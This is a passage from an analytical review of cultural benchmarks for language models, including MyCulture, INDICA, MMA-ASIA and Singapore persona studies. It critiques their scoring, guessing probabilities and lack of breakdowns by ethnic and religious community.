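The baseline is also debatable because it treats each region as equally representative of India, although their populations differ. Someone who asks about "Indian" customs without naming a region might reasonably expect the answer that most Indians would give. A better reply would mention that customs vary, but the format allowed only a single letter as an answer.

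### Region, not religion or caste

INDICA measures differences between regions. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that customs may also vary with religion, caste and gender within a region, and that their sample may lean towards Indians who speak English and use the internet. They did not analyse any of these traits, or ethnicity. The regions are also broad, and the South alone includes speakers of Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, who have different food and festivals.

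The threshold works the same way within each region as in a national benchmark. Muslims were about 14 percent of India's population in the 2011 census. If a region had that share and its five respondents were a random sample, there would be an 85 percent chance of at most one Muslim among them. Four Hindus who agreed would then set the region's gold answer, whatever the fifth person wrote. Some of the questions also favor the Hindu majority. One of the examples that the makers wrote for GPT-4 to follow asks what people often offer to deities, which hardly applies to Muslims or Christians.

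Across the 611 questions, the regions failed to reach a gold answer in 1,425 of 3,055 cases. The East failed most often, which Madhusudan and colleagues take as a sign of greater diversity within the region. Religion or caste may explain some of these failures and chance may explain others, but INDICA's results do not show which.

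## MyCulture, a benchmark for Malaysia's several communities

Gold answers set by region, like INDICA's, suit Malaysia poorly because its communities often live side by side. Hew and colleagues released MyCulture in August 2025 to test knowledge of all the country's main communities.

Malaysia has 34.4 million people, of whom 31.0 million are citizens. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Demographic Statistics Malaysia, Second Quarter 2026* (2026) classifies 58.4 percent of citizens as Malay, 22.0 percent as Chinese, 12.3 percent as "Other Bumiputera", 6.5 percent as Indian and 0.8 percent as something else. Bumiputera ("sons of the soil") is the official term for Malays and indigenous peoples together, so "Other Bumiputera" means the indigenous peoples who are not Malay. The department's *Demographic Statistic Malaysia, First Quarter 2026* (2026) lists the Kadazandusun, Bajau and Murut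 of Sabah and the Iban, Bidayuh and Melanau of Sarawak among them. None of these peoples is large; the Iban, for example, are about 2.3 percent of citizens.

The five official categories give a fractionalisation index of 0.591, almost the same as the 0.588 that Alesina and colleagues calculated from 1996 data. The true value is a little higher, because "Other Bumiputera" includes more than one group.

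In the 2020 census, which also counted non-citizens, 63.5 percent of Malaysia's population was Muslim, 18.7 percent Buddhist, 9.1 percent Christian and 6.1 percent Hindu. The constitution defines Malays as Muslims, but the other communities each include several religions.

### Six topics and two formats

MyCulture has 1,326 questions in Malay about arts, dress, customs, entertainment, food and religion. Each comes in two formats, for a total of 2,652 items. Two of its creators had also worked on MalayMMLU.

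Local experts checked the questions, but Hew and colleagues do not say where the questions came from, how many experts there were, or which communities the experts belonged to. A reader therefore can't tell whether anyone who celebrates Gawai, the Iban harvest festival, checked the questions about Sarawak.

There are three types of question. The paper has an example of each, translated here from Malay:

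| Type | Question | Items | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose all that are true | Which of these relate to traditional Malaysian food? | Four statements, about nasi lemak, satay, rendang and kuih | The ones about nasi lemak and rendang |
| Put in order | Arrange the main activities of Chinese New Year in Malaysia. | Cleaning the house, a big family meal, giving red packets of money, a lion dance | In the order listed |
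| Match | Match each traditional dress with its state of origin. | Baju Melayu cekak musang, baju kurung teluk belanga, Iban dress and baju bodo, with Terengganu, Johor, Sarawak and Sabah | In the order listed |

In the closed format, the model also sees four possible answers, such as "I, III" or "I, II, III", and picks one. In the format Hew and colleagues call open-ended, it sees only the statements and has to put the answer together itself. It doesn't have to come up with any facts, but under exact-match scoring it gets credit only if every part of its answer is right.

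A single gold answer is sensible for the question about Chinese New Year, because the question names one community's festival and the answer only has to be right for people who celebrate it. Families clean the house beforehand and eat together on the eve, but the order of red packets and lion dances can vary because both go on for days afterwards. A family that sees a lion dance before handing out any packets would choose an answer that the benchmark counts as wrong.

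A more basic problem with the dress question is that "state of origin" is inaccurate. The baju bodo is a dress of the Bugis and Makassar peoples, and it comes from Sulawesi in Indonesia. A model can still find the expected answer by elimination, because many Bugis live in Sabah.

In both the ordering and the matching example, the stricter version already lists the items in the correct order, so a model that copied the list would get full marks. The makers may have tidied up these examples for print. If the actual questions are also in order, the scores on them mean very little, so anyone who uses the benchmark should check the items and shuffle them.

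### Results for 14 models

Hew and colleagues tested every model on both formats. They then repeated the stricter test with a structured reply, in which the model has to fill in a fixed template instead of writing freely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Closed | Stricter, free reply | Stricter, structured reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.0 | 33.9 | 37.4 |
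| SEA-LION v3 (70B) | 64.2 | 37.9 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 37.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.3 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| MaLLaM Small 2.5 | 61.5 | 19.5 | 38.3 |
| MaLLaM Tiny 2.5 | 61.4 | 18.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 60.5 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 60.0 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| SEA-LION v3 (8B) | 47.1 | 22.4 | 26.9 |
| SeaLLMs v3 (7B) | 45.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| SeaLLMs v3 (1.5B) | 43.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 36.7 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
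| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 29.4 | 2.7 | 17.9 |

SEA-LION and SeaLLMs are models for Southeast Asia, and MaLLaM is a Malaysian one. The figures in brackets are the number of parameters in billions, a rough measure of a model's size.

Every model scores at least 17 points lower in the stricter, free-reply format. Hew and colleagues conclude that the closed format makes models appear more competent than they are.

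Part of the fall in scores comes from the reply format and has nothing to do with Malaysia. Both MaLLaM models lose about 42 points when they reply freely but regain 19 when they fill in a template, so they could evidently answer more questions correctly than their free replies suggested. Hew and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 drops to 2.9 percent with the template because it did not follow the template. The reply format also changes which model comes first, since the larger SEA-LION beats GPT-4o when both use the template.

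Hew and colleagues suggest that training on Southeast Asian text helped SEA-LION. That is plausible, but SEA-LION is also one of the largest models in the test, and there is no score for Llama 3.1 70B, the general model its developers built it on. Without that score, it is impossible to tell how much of SEA-LION's result comes from the regional training and how much from the base model.

These models all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models know. Nobody seems to have published MyCulture results for newer ones. The closest figures come from other tests. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of 1,064 cultural questions in 11 languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9 percent correctly and 29.6 percent wrongly. The Malaysian company behind ILMU, a model trained for Malaysian users, claims in YTL Power International's *YTL AI Labs Launches ILMU* that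 ILMU has the highest MalayMMLU score of any frontier model, but MalayMMLU mainly tests school subjects.

### The chance of guessing right

Hew and colleagues argue for the stricter format partly by calculating how often a blind guess would succeed for each of their three types when there are four items.

The paper's figure for the chance of guessing which statements are true is correct. Each of the four statements can be in or out of the answer, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations, or 15 without the empty one. A random guess therefore succeeds 1 time in 15, or 6.7 percent.

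For ordering they get 1 in 64, from

$$4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64$$

These are the numbers of ways to arrange one, two, three and four of the items. But the question requires all four, so only the last number counts, and the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 24. The larger total would apply only if the question didn't specify how many items belonged in the answer.

The MyCulture paper gives the chance of guessing a matching question correctly as 1 in 576, where 576 is $(4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1)^2$, which counts every order of the dresses and every order of the states. But the order of the dresses makes no difference, because "A-i, B-ii" and "B-ii, A-i" are the same answer. With one state for each dress, there are only 24 possible answers, as there are for ordering. Matching is therefore no harder to guess than ordering, although the paper ranks it as much harder.

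| Type, with four items | Paper's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made answers | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Choose all that are true | 1 in 15 | 1 in 15 |
| Put in order | 1 in 64 | 1 in 24 |
| Match one to one | 1 in 576 | 1 in 24 |

The first lemma in the paper has a similar mistake. For a question where only the *k* correct items exist and the model must name all of them, it gives the chance of guessing correctly as 1 in *k*!, which is 1 in 24 for four items. But the score in that part of the paper ignores order, so there is only one way to choose four items out of four, and a guesser would always succeed.

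According to the second lemma, which relies on *k*!, the stricter format is always at least *k*!/4 times harder to guess than a question with four ready-made answers. If four out of five items are correct (*k* = 4), it would be at least six times harder. But there are only five ways to choose four items out of five, so a guess succeeds 1 time in 5, only slightly less often than the 1 in 4 for a four-answer question.

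None of this changes the measured scores, and the stricter format is still harder to guess. But the corrected figures help in interpreting the table. If most questions have four items, blind guessing would score between 4 and 7 percent. With free replies, Llama 3.2 and the smaller SeaLLMs model score below that. A lack of knowledge alone can't explain this, so they must often have failed to answer in the right form.

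### How exact-match scoring lowers the score

If GPT-4o either knew the whole answer to a question or guessed blindly, its closed score would mean that it knew 57 percent of the answers, since guessing on the other 43 percent would add about 11 points. Its stricter score would mean that it knew about 35 percent. The questions are the same, so these two percentages should be equal. Because they differ, blind guessing cannot be the only reason for the fall in its score.

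The rest can come from partial knowledge. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right with probability $p^4$:

| Correct on each statement | Correct on all four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 79% | 39% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |

A model that is right about 79 percent of individual statements would thus score about the same as GPT-4o does in the stricter format.

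The same model does much better in the closed format, because the ready-made answers correct some of its mistakes. In the food question, they are "I, III", "I, II, III", "II, IV" and "I, III, IV". Suppose the model picks whichever is closest to its own judgements. If it is wrong only about nasi lemak (statement I), its own answer would be "III", which isn't on offer, and the closest option is still the correct one. It mostly needs to be right about satay and kuih. With *p* at 0.79, it picks the correct option about 61 percent of the time:

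$$0.79^2 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.21^2}{2}\right) = 0.61$$

The part in brackets covers the rare case where the model is wrong about both nasi lemak and rendang, and two options are equally close. So a model with the same knowledge scores 61 percent in one format and 39 percent in the other. GPT-4o's actual scores were 68 and 38 percent. This is a toy calculation based on one question, but it accounts for most of the fall without assuming that the model knows less about Malaysia than its closed score suggested.

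The dress question is even easier in its closed form. All four answer options place the baju Melayu in Terengganu, and only one places Iban dress in Sarawak, so a model that knows where the Iban live can answer correctly without knowing anything about clothes. Hew and colleagues are right that the closed format overstates what models know in this way. But the stricter format understates it, because a model that gets three of the four foods right scores zero, the same as a model that gets them all wrong.

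This scoring affects comparisons between communities as well as between models. A model that was right about 95 percent of statements on Malay customs and 70 percent of those on indigenous customs would score 81 percent for Malays and 24 percent for indigenous peoples on questions with four statements about one community. The gap would grow from 25 points to 57. If half the statements in each question were about Malays and half about indigenous peoples, the model would score 44 percent, and nobody could tell from that score where its knowledge was weak.

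Giving credit for each statement would avoid this without requiring new questions. Guessing would then earn about 50 percent on the true-or-false statements, so the makers would have to publish that baseline alongside the scores.

### No scores for the separate communities

MyCulture criticizes earlier national benchmarks for suiting more homogeneous countries, and its own questions cover several communities. But it reports only a total score for each model, with no breakdown by ethnic group, religion or question type. It also gives no scores by topic or region, although it sorts its questions by topic and by East and West Malaysia.

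The paper also does not give the number of questions about each community. If the numbers followed the population, about 86 of the 1,326 questions would be about Indians and 31 about the Iban. A model could get all of these wrong and lose less than nine points. MyCulture therefore can't show which communities a model does worse on, which is probably what a Malaysian user would most want to know.

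### Prompts in Malay, English and Chinese

Hew and colleagues also tested whether the language of the prompt matters by giving seven models the stricter questions with instructions in Malay, English or Chinese. Six did better with English instructions than with Malay ones, and five did better with Chinese than with Malay.

The language of the instructions made little difference to the best models' scores. GPT-4o scored 38.4 percent with Malay instructions, 39.0 with English and 37.9 with Chinese. With 1,326 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, though comparisons on the same questions are somewhat more precise. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.6 points higher with English instructions than with Malay. The MaLLaM models scored 4 to 7 points higher with English or Chinese, while the small SEA-LION fell from 22.4 percent with Malay to 8.1 with English.

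Hew and colleagues infer from these results that models learn about Malaysian culture mainly through English and Chinese. The experiment can't support that, because only the language of the instructions changed, while the questions stayed in Malay. A model may follow English instructions better. The MaLLaM models, which gained so much from a reply template, also gained more than the others from a change of instructions, which fits this simpler explanation.

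### Separating language skill from cultural knowledge

Even if the whole question had been translated, the model could score higher in English either because it retrieves more of the relevant knowledge in English or just because it is better at English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two causes in *The Masked Advantage*.

The study tested about 80 models on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Korean and Arabic but not Malay. Some questions depend on local culture and come mostly from regional exams, while the others are culturally neutral. Every question exists in both the local language and English, so each model gets four scores per local language, one for each type of question in each version.

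Because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, raw percentages are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues use a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability $\theta$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. Each model has a separate ability for each set of questions in each language. The calculation then takes two steps. On neutral questions, local-language ability minus English ability measures language skill. On cultural questions, the same subtraction measures language skill and access to cultural knowledge together. Taking the first difference away from the second leaves the access to knowledge.

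For Telugu and Nepali, the average difference was −1.22 on neutral questions and −0.27 on cultural ones. On a question that a model gets right half the time in English, these correspond to 23 and 43 percent in the local language. So the models did worse in the local language on both sets, but much less so on local culture, and the remaining advantage for the local language is

$$-0.27 - (-1.22) = 0.95$$

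This figure was positive in 98 percent of the model-language pairs the paper charts, even though models were always better at neutral questions in English. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a smaller language handicap, and in most languages they did better on cultural questions in the local language than in English even before correction.

The correction assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged. This is doubtful, and any difficulty added by translation would inflate the local language's advantage, because the neutral questions were translated from English into the local language and the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. If each translation lowers a model's measured ability by 0.3, the local language appears to have an advantage of 0.6 that has nothing to do with knowledge. The groups of languages in the study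 had average advantages between 0.68 and 0.95. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions, which should have limited the loss, but words for local dishes or ceremonies may have no good English equivalent. The local-language advantage is probably real but smaller than measured.

MyCulture has no neutral questions for comparison, so its results can't be corrected in this way. Which language counts as local is also unclear in Malaysia. Much of what people write about Chinese New Year in Penang is in Chinese, and Tamil may be the better language for asking about Thaipusam, a Hindu festival. Malay is a reasonable choice for a national test, since it is the national language and children study it at school. But a low score on Malay questions about Thaipusam could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it would have answered correctly in Tamil.

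### Singapore in four languages

*MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same questions about a country in several of its languages. It has 27,000 questions about eight Asian countries. Singapore is the only country with questions in four languages, which are its official ones (English, Malay, Chinese and Tamil). Five people aged 18 to 28 wrote the Singapore questions, and four others reviewed them. The paper lists their gender and education but not their ethnicity.

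Some questions have more than one correct option, and these are also scored by exact match. One asks which common noodle dishes often include prawns and lime. The answer is both char kway teow and fried Hokkien mee, and a model that names only one gets no credit.

On the 500 text-only questions about Singapore, five of the seven models that Zheng and colleagues tested had these scores, in percent:

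| Model | English | Malay | Tamil | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4 | 39.0 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 31.6 | 29.8 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 33.6 | 28.8 | 19.4 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 29.2 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

All seven models did best in English, which is unsurprising because English is the language of schools and government in Singapore and about half of residents speak it at home. The low scores in Chinese are more surprising, because the web has far more text in Chinese than in Malay or Tamil. GPT-4o also did badly in Chinese on questions about China (36.0 percent, compared with 50.2 in English), so it may have had a general problem with the Chinese prompts. Claude did equally well in both languages on questions about China, so its weakness in Chinese seems specific to questions about Singapore, perhaps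 because Singaporeans know many local things by Malay, Hokkien or English names.

Zheng and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer, right or wrong, in all four languages. No model did so for more than 45 percent of the Singapore questions. Gemini did best, on questions about images, but its English and Chinese answers to those questions agreed only 55 percent of the time. So two Singaporeans who ask the same question in different languages will often get different answers, and a score in English alone overestimates how well a model answers a Tamil speaker.

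The questions are the same in all four languages, so these differences depend on the language of the question, not on whose customs it is about. In the Singapore data from Ousidhoum and colleagues, native speakers of each language supplied the answers, so language and community vary together. To find out whether a model knows less about Deepavali, the Hindu festival of lights, than about Chinese New Year, and whether asking in Tamil would help, researchers would have to ask about both festivals in Tamil and a second language and report all four scores.

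## Whether models reproduce the differing values of communities within one country

Several studies from 2026 compare models' answers with those of separate ethnic or religious communities, or come close to doing so. They measure values rather than cultural knowledge, so a model could do well on all of them without knowing, for example, what food each community serves at weddings. They are still the best evidence so far that is broken down by ethnicity and religion. MyCulture has no scores by community, and Madhusudan and colleagues left religion and caste in India to later work.

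### Where Singapore's communities disagree

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 214 questions from the World Values Survey and its Singapore sample of 2,012 people. They grouped people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and by pairs of these traits, such as Malay women or Chinese Buddhists. They kept the 98 subgroups with at least 30 members. For each question, they treated a subgroup's most common answer as the correct answer for that subgroup.

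To find out which questions divide the country, they devised the Modal Diversity Score. It takes a set of subgroups, such as all combinations of age and religion, and measures how widely their modal answers are spread:

$$\text{MDS} = \frac{-\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m}{\log_2(\min(S, C))}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of subgroups whose modal answer is *m*, *S* is the number of subgroups and *C* is the number of options. The numerator is the Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all subgroups have the same modal answer and rises as their modal answers become more varied. The denominator is the maximum possible entropy, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

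Suppose that a question has five options, and that six of eight subgroups have one modal answer and the other two have another. The score is

$$\frac{-(0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25)}{\log_2 5} = \frac{0.811}{2.322} = 0.35$$

An even split of four and four would give 0.43.

The table gives the average score for each category of question. As a check, Tan and colleagues also compared the subgroups' full distributions of answers. The last column gives the average Wasserstein distance between two subgroups as a share of the answer scale.

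| Category | Questions | All subgroups agree | Modal Diversity Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 12 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.147 |
| Science and technology | 6 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.050 |
| Political culture | 23 | 2 | 0.259 | 0.056 |
| Social values and norms | 24 | 2 | 0.249 | 0.067 |
| Migration | 10 | 2 | 0.227 | 0.063 |
| Economic values | 6 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.058 |
| Corruption | 8 | 2 | 0.220 | 0.044 |
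| Security | 20 | 10 | 0.204 | 0.063 |
| Political participation | 35 | 4 | 0.173 | 0.081 |
| Happiness and well-being | 11 | 6 | 0.130 | 0.036 |
| Ethical values | 23 | 6 | 0.109 | 0.066 |
| Social capital and trust | 36 | 15 | 0.084 | 0.051 |

Religious values divide Singaporeans most on both measures, but the two rankings otherwise have almost nothing in common. Science and technology ranks second on the Modal Diversity Score but near the bottom on distance, probably because subgroups choose different but neighbouring points on a ten-point scale.

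On 49 questions, the most common answer is the same in every subgroup. For instance, respondents in each subgroup most often agree that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. But when asked how much they worry about a war, women over 35 most often answer "very much", while younger women and men of every age most often answer "not much".

Some of the measured disagreement must be noise, because the most common answer in a subgroup of 30 people can easily differ by chance from the most common answer in the whole community. Tan and colleagues reply that the most common answers lead by about the same margin in small subgroups as in large ones, but the same margin is less reliable in a smaller sample. If 35 percent of a community prefer one answer and 25 percent another, the two will appear in the wrong order in roughly a quarter of samples of 30 people and about 1 percent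 of samples of 300.

### Predicting each subgroup's modal answer

Tan and colleagues then gave models a persona, telling them to answer as "a typical Singaporean" of a given kind, such as one who is Chinese and Buddhist. Like a prompt that names a country, a persona tests how well a model predicts a group's answers, rather than which opinions the model expresses by default.

Across 48 subgroups, each defined by two of age, ethnicity and religion, GPT-4.1 chose the most common answer 57.4 percent of the time. Seven small open models averaged 45.0 percent.

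Singapore's communities mostly agree, so many of GPT-4.1's errors seem to have been about Singaporeans in general rather than about differences between communities. The average Modal Diversity Score over all 214 questions is only 0.187. With at most ten options per question, the average entropy is at most 0.187 × 3.32 = 0.62, so on average at least $2^{-0.62}$, or 65 percent, of the subgroups must share the same modal answer. A model that ignored the persona and always gave the most widely shared answer would probably have beaten GPT-4.1, but Tan and colleagues report no such baseline.

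The researchers also asked for answers in free text. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to answer as a Buddhist woman whether the government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. It replied in colloquial Singaporean English, referred to Buddhist compassion, and concluded that the government "probably should have the right". A reader could easily take this for an authentic reply, but the most common answer in the survey was "definitely should not".

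### Which communities models predict best

According to the paper, models do better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. The detailed results, averaged over the seven open models, only partly support this. In the table, "error" is the average distance between a model's answer and the most common answer, as a percentage of the answer scale.

| Persona | People in the survey | Correct (%) | Error (%) | Error after fine-tuning (%) |
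|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,549 | 44.1 | 27.9 | 15.7 |
| Indian | 190 | 44.6 | 28.8 | 16.6 |
| Malay | 236 | 41.1 | 30.7 | 19.1 |
| Protestant | 347 | 50.7 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Catholic | 126 | 47.4 | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| No religion | 472 | 46.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| Hindu | 111 | 45.9 | 27.2 | 15.8 |
| Muslim | 275 | 45.1 | 27.9 | 18.1 |
| Buddhist | 525 | 43.4 | 28.0 | 17.1 |

Accuracy is nearly the same for men (44.8 percent) and women (44.5 percent). It is highest for the youngest group, at 47.5 percent, but higher for people over 65 than for those aged 35 to 44. Of the three ethnic groups, accuracy is lowest for Malays and about the same for Indians and Chinese.

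The clearest advantage is for Christians, with the models getting Protestants' answers right much more often than Buddhists', although Buddhists are the largest religious group in the sample. The gap also appears within the Chinese majority, where the models got 49.4 percent of Protestants' answers right and 44.4 percent of Buddhists', barely more than the 44.0 percent for Malay Muslims. A benchmark with separate scores only for Chinese, Malays and Indians would miss this difference. One possible reason for it is that Singapore's Christians use English more than its Buddhists do, and the models' training texts are largely in English.

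A European study of much newer models found a similar advantage for Protestants. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without assigning them a persona. They scored how closely the replies matched those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was weaker for Muslims than for any other group, at 0.035 below the average and about 0.05 below Protestants. The gap with Protestants is equivalent to roughly half a point on a ten-point question. For people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority, the match was 0.01 below the average.

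Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gay rights and gender equality could explain some of the religious differences, since most models either support equal rights or decline to answer. Geography could also explain some, because the averages pool all 30 countries and many of Europe's Protestants live in Scandinavia, where people are among the closest to the models. Sweden and Bulgaria, the two extremes, are 0.09 apart. The figures therefore don't show how far Muslims and Protestants in the same country differ in their distance from the models.

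### What fine-tuning changes

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the seven open models by training them further on a small set of examples, the most common answers of 50 subgroups. They then tested the models on the other 48 subgroups. For example, a model might learn from the answers of Malays and of people aged 35 to 44 as separate groups, then have to answer for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asia, rose from 35.6 to 72.0 percent and overtook GPT-4.1. Tan and colleagues take the gains as a sign that models can put a persona together from its parts. However, the training and test sets used the same 214 questions. A model that had only learned the usual Singaporean answer to each question would also have improved a lot, because most subgroups give that answer.

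Whether fine-tuning improves fairness across subgroups depends on the measure. Tan and colleagues divide the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup scores by the highest score. Fine-tuning narrowed this relative gap from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy, but widened it from 0.280 to 0.336 for error, which also reflects how far off a wrong answer is.

Fine-tuning left no group worse off, even though the gap widened. The error for Malays fell from 30.7 to 19.1 percent of the scale and the error for Chinese people from 27.9 to 15.7, so the error for Malays went from 10 percent higher to 22 percent higher. The error for Muslims was level with that for Buddhists before fine-tuning and a point higher afterwards. Across combinations of age and ethnicity, the gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank slightly, from 8.1 to 7.0 points, but grew relative to the remaining error.

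### Too little variation

A subgroup's most common answer leaves out members who answered differently. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tried to reproduce that variation with a newer model. For each of the 2,012 people in the same Singapore survey, they gave GPT-5.4 the person's religion, ethnicity and 12 other traits, then had it answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics as that person 30 times.

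The standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 23 to 24 percent of that of the real answers. On eight questions, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer for everybody. One was whether claiming government benefits without being entitled to them can be justified. Real Singaporeans averaged 2.51 on a scale where 1 means "never", while every simulated Singaporean answered 1. The model kept much more of the spread on homosexuality, about two thirds.

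About 40 percent of the simulated answers matched those of the person being simulated. A very high figure would be unrealistic, because two Chinese Buddhist women of the same age and schooling can disagree about divorce. The lack of variation in the answers is more informative, since the model had 30 attempts per person. A test that scores only the most common answer, as KorNAT's simplest score does, rewards this lack of variation. Lam and colleagues do not break down their results by community, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.4 understates variation among minorities more than among the majority.

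Models also underestimate differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four recent models' estimates with ratings given mostly by students in 90 societies. It found that the models estimated the differences at 43 to 49 percent of their measured size.

### Are models worse in diverse countries?

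If models understate disagreement, they might do worst where the population is most divided. Pothugunta and Lalor tested this with cultural consensus theory, which calculates the consensus answer by averaging people's answers and giving more weight to people with greater "competence", meaning those closer to the majority.

The weights come from an agreement matrix, which contains the correlation between every pair of people's answers. Its first factor (the leading eigenvector) is the single pattern that accounts for most of the agreement, and it has one value for each person. Pothugunta and Lalor divide each person's value by a value near the top of the range, so nearly all competence scores lie between 0 and 1.

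The matrix also shows how strong the consensus is. Each factor has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for, and the strength is the first factor's share of the total:

$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}$$

In the simplest case, every pair among *N* people has the same correlation *r*. The first eigenvalue is then $1 + (N-1)r$ and all the eigenvalues sum to *N*, so the first eigenvalue's share of the total is very close to *r* in a large sample. A strength of 0.3 means that two people's answers correlate at about 0.3.

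Pothugunta and Lalor compared five countries with low ethnic fractionalisation, such as Japan and the Netherlands, with five where it is high, such as Malaysia and Peru. They asked ten models to answer as someone from each country, with six versions of the prompt, and treated each country's 60 sets of answers as 60 respondents. For each of 12 domains, they checked how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one after rounding, and how much stronger or weaker the models' consensus was than the human consensus.

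Some of the results, including the largest differences in each direction:

| Domain | Match, diverse countries | Match, less diverse countries | Model minus human consensus, diverse | Model minus human consensus, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Security | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.080 | −0.071 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.031 | −0.305 |
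| Migration | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Political culture | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.150 | 0.040 |

Averaged over all 12 domains, the models matched the human consensus on 50 percent of questions in the diverse countries and 53 percent in the less diverse ones. When each domain was tested separately, the gap between the two groups was significant at the 5 percent level in three. The models did better in the less diverse countries on migration and political culture, and better in the diverse countries on security. None of these differences remained significant after a correction for the chance of false positives across 12 tests.

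The strength of consensus differed significantly in one domain, happiness and well-being. The models' consensus was much weaker than people's in the less diverse countries but nearly as strong in the diverse ones, so if anything the models did better in the diverse countries. Diversity may not be the reason, because the questions in this domain are about going without food, medicine, cash or shelter, and feeling unsafe from crime at home. In Japan or the Netherlands, nearly everybody can say that these things never happen to them, while in Peru or Colombia people's experiences differ more.

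The study therefore gives little support to the view that models do worse in diverse countries, but it does not rule it out. With only five countries in each group, even the difference between 0.25 and 0.65 on migration was not significant in the corrected test. Some domains have only a few questions, and the match on happiness was 11 out of 25 in one group and 9 out of 25 in the other. Most of the ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Phi-3, were already old when the study came out. Sorting the countries by religious diversity would also produce different groups.

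A more basic limit is that the prompts name a country but never a community. The consensus answer mostly reflects the majority, so a model could match Malaysia's consensus on every question and still be wrong about Malaysian Indians.

### Religion in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) examines religion directly, using Pew Research Center surveys from 12 countries and territories, including India, Sri Lanka, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options with the distribution of the public's answers. One of its measures is the representativeness score of Santurkar and colleagues, which equals 1 when the two distributions match.

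Another measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, first averages the two distributions and then calculates how far each is from the average. If $p_k$ is the public's share for option *k*, $q_k$ is the model's and $m_k$ is the mean of the two, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question and the model splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.09. The representativeness score for the same mismatch is 0.70, so the two scales are not comparable.

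Shankar and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that models consistently misrepresent religious views. GPT-4o mini's representativeness was 95.2 percent on non-religious questions and 90.2 percent on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 94.6 and 89.9 percent. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence was no worse on religious questions for either model. When the researchers split the non-religious questions by topic, GPT-4o mini scored 95.2 percent on politics, 92.8 on miscellaneous topics and 88.8 on demographic ones. The 95.2 percent therefore can't be the average for all non-religious questions, and religion is not the model's weakest subject. The sorting was also crude, because a question counted as religious only if it contained "religion" or "religious", so one about God or prayer might not have qualified.

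These comparisons all measure models against whole national populations. About four in five Indians are Hindu, so a model could come close to the Indian average while badly misrepresenting the values of Indian Muslims or Christians.

The paper's results for minorities come from IndiBias, a separate test of stereotypes. The model is given a favourable and an unfavourable scenario about a religious community and picks the more plausible one. Shankar and colleagues convert the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and subtract the favourable scenarios' rating from the unfavourable scenarios' rating. A positive score means that the model picks the unfavourable scenarios as more plausible.

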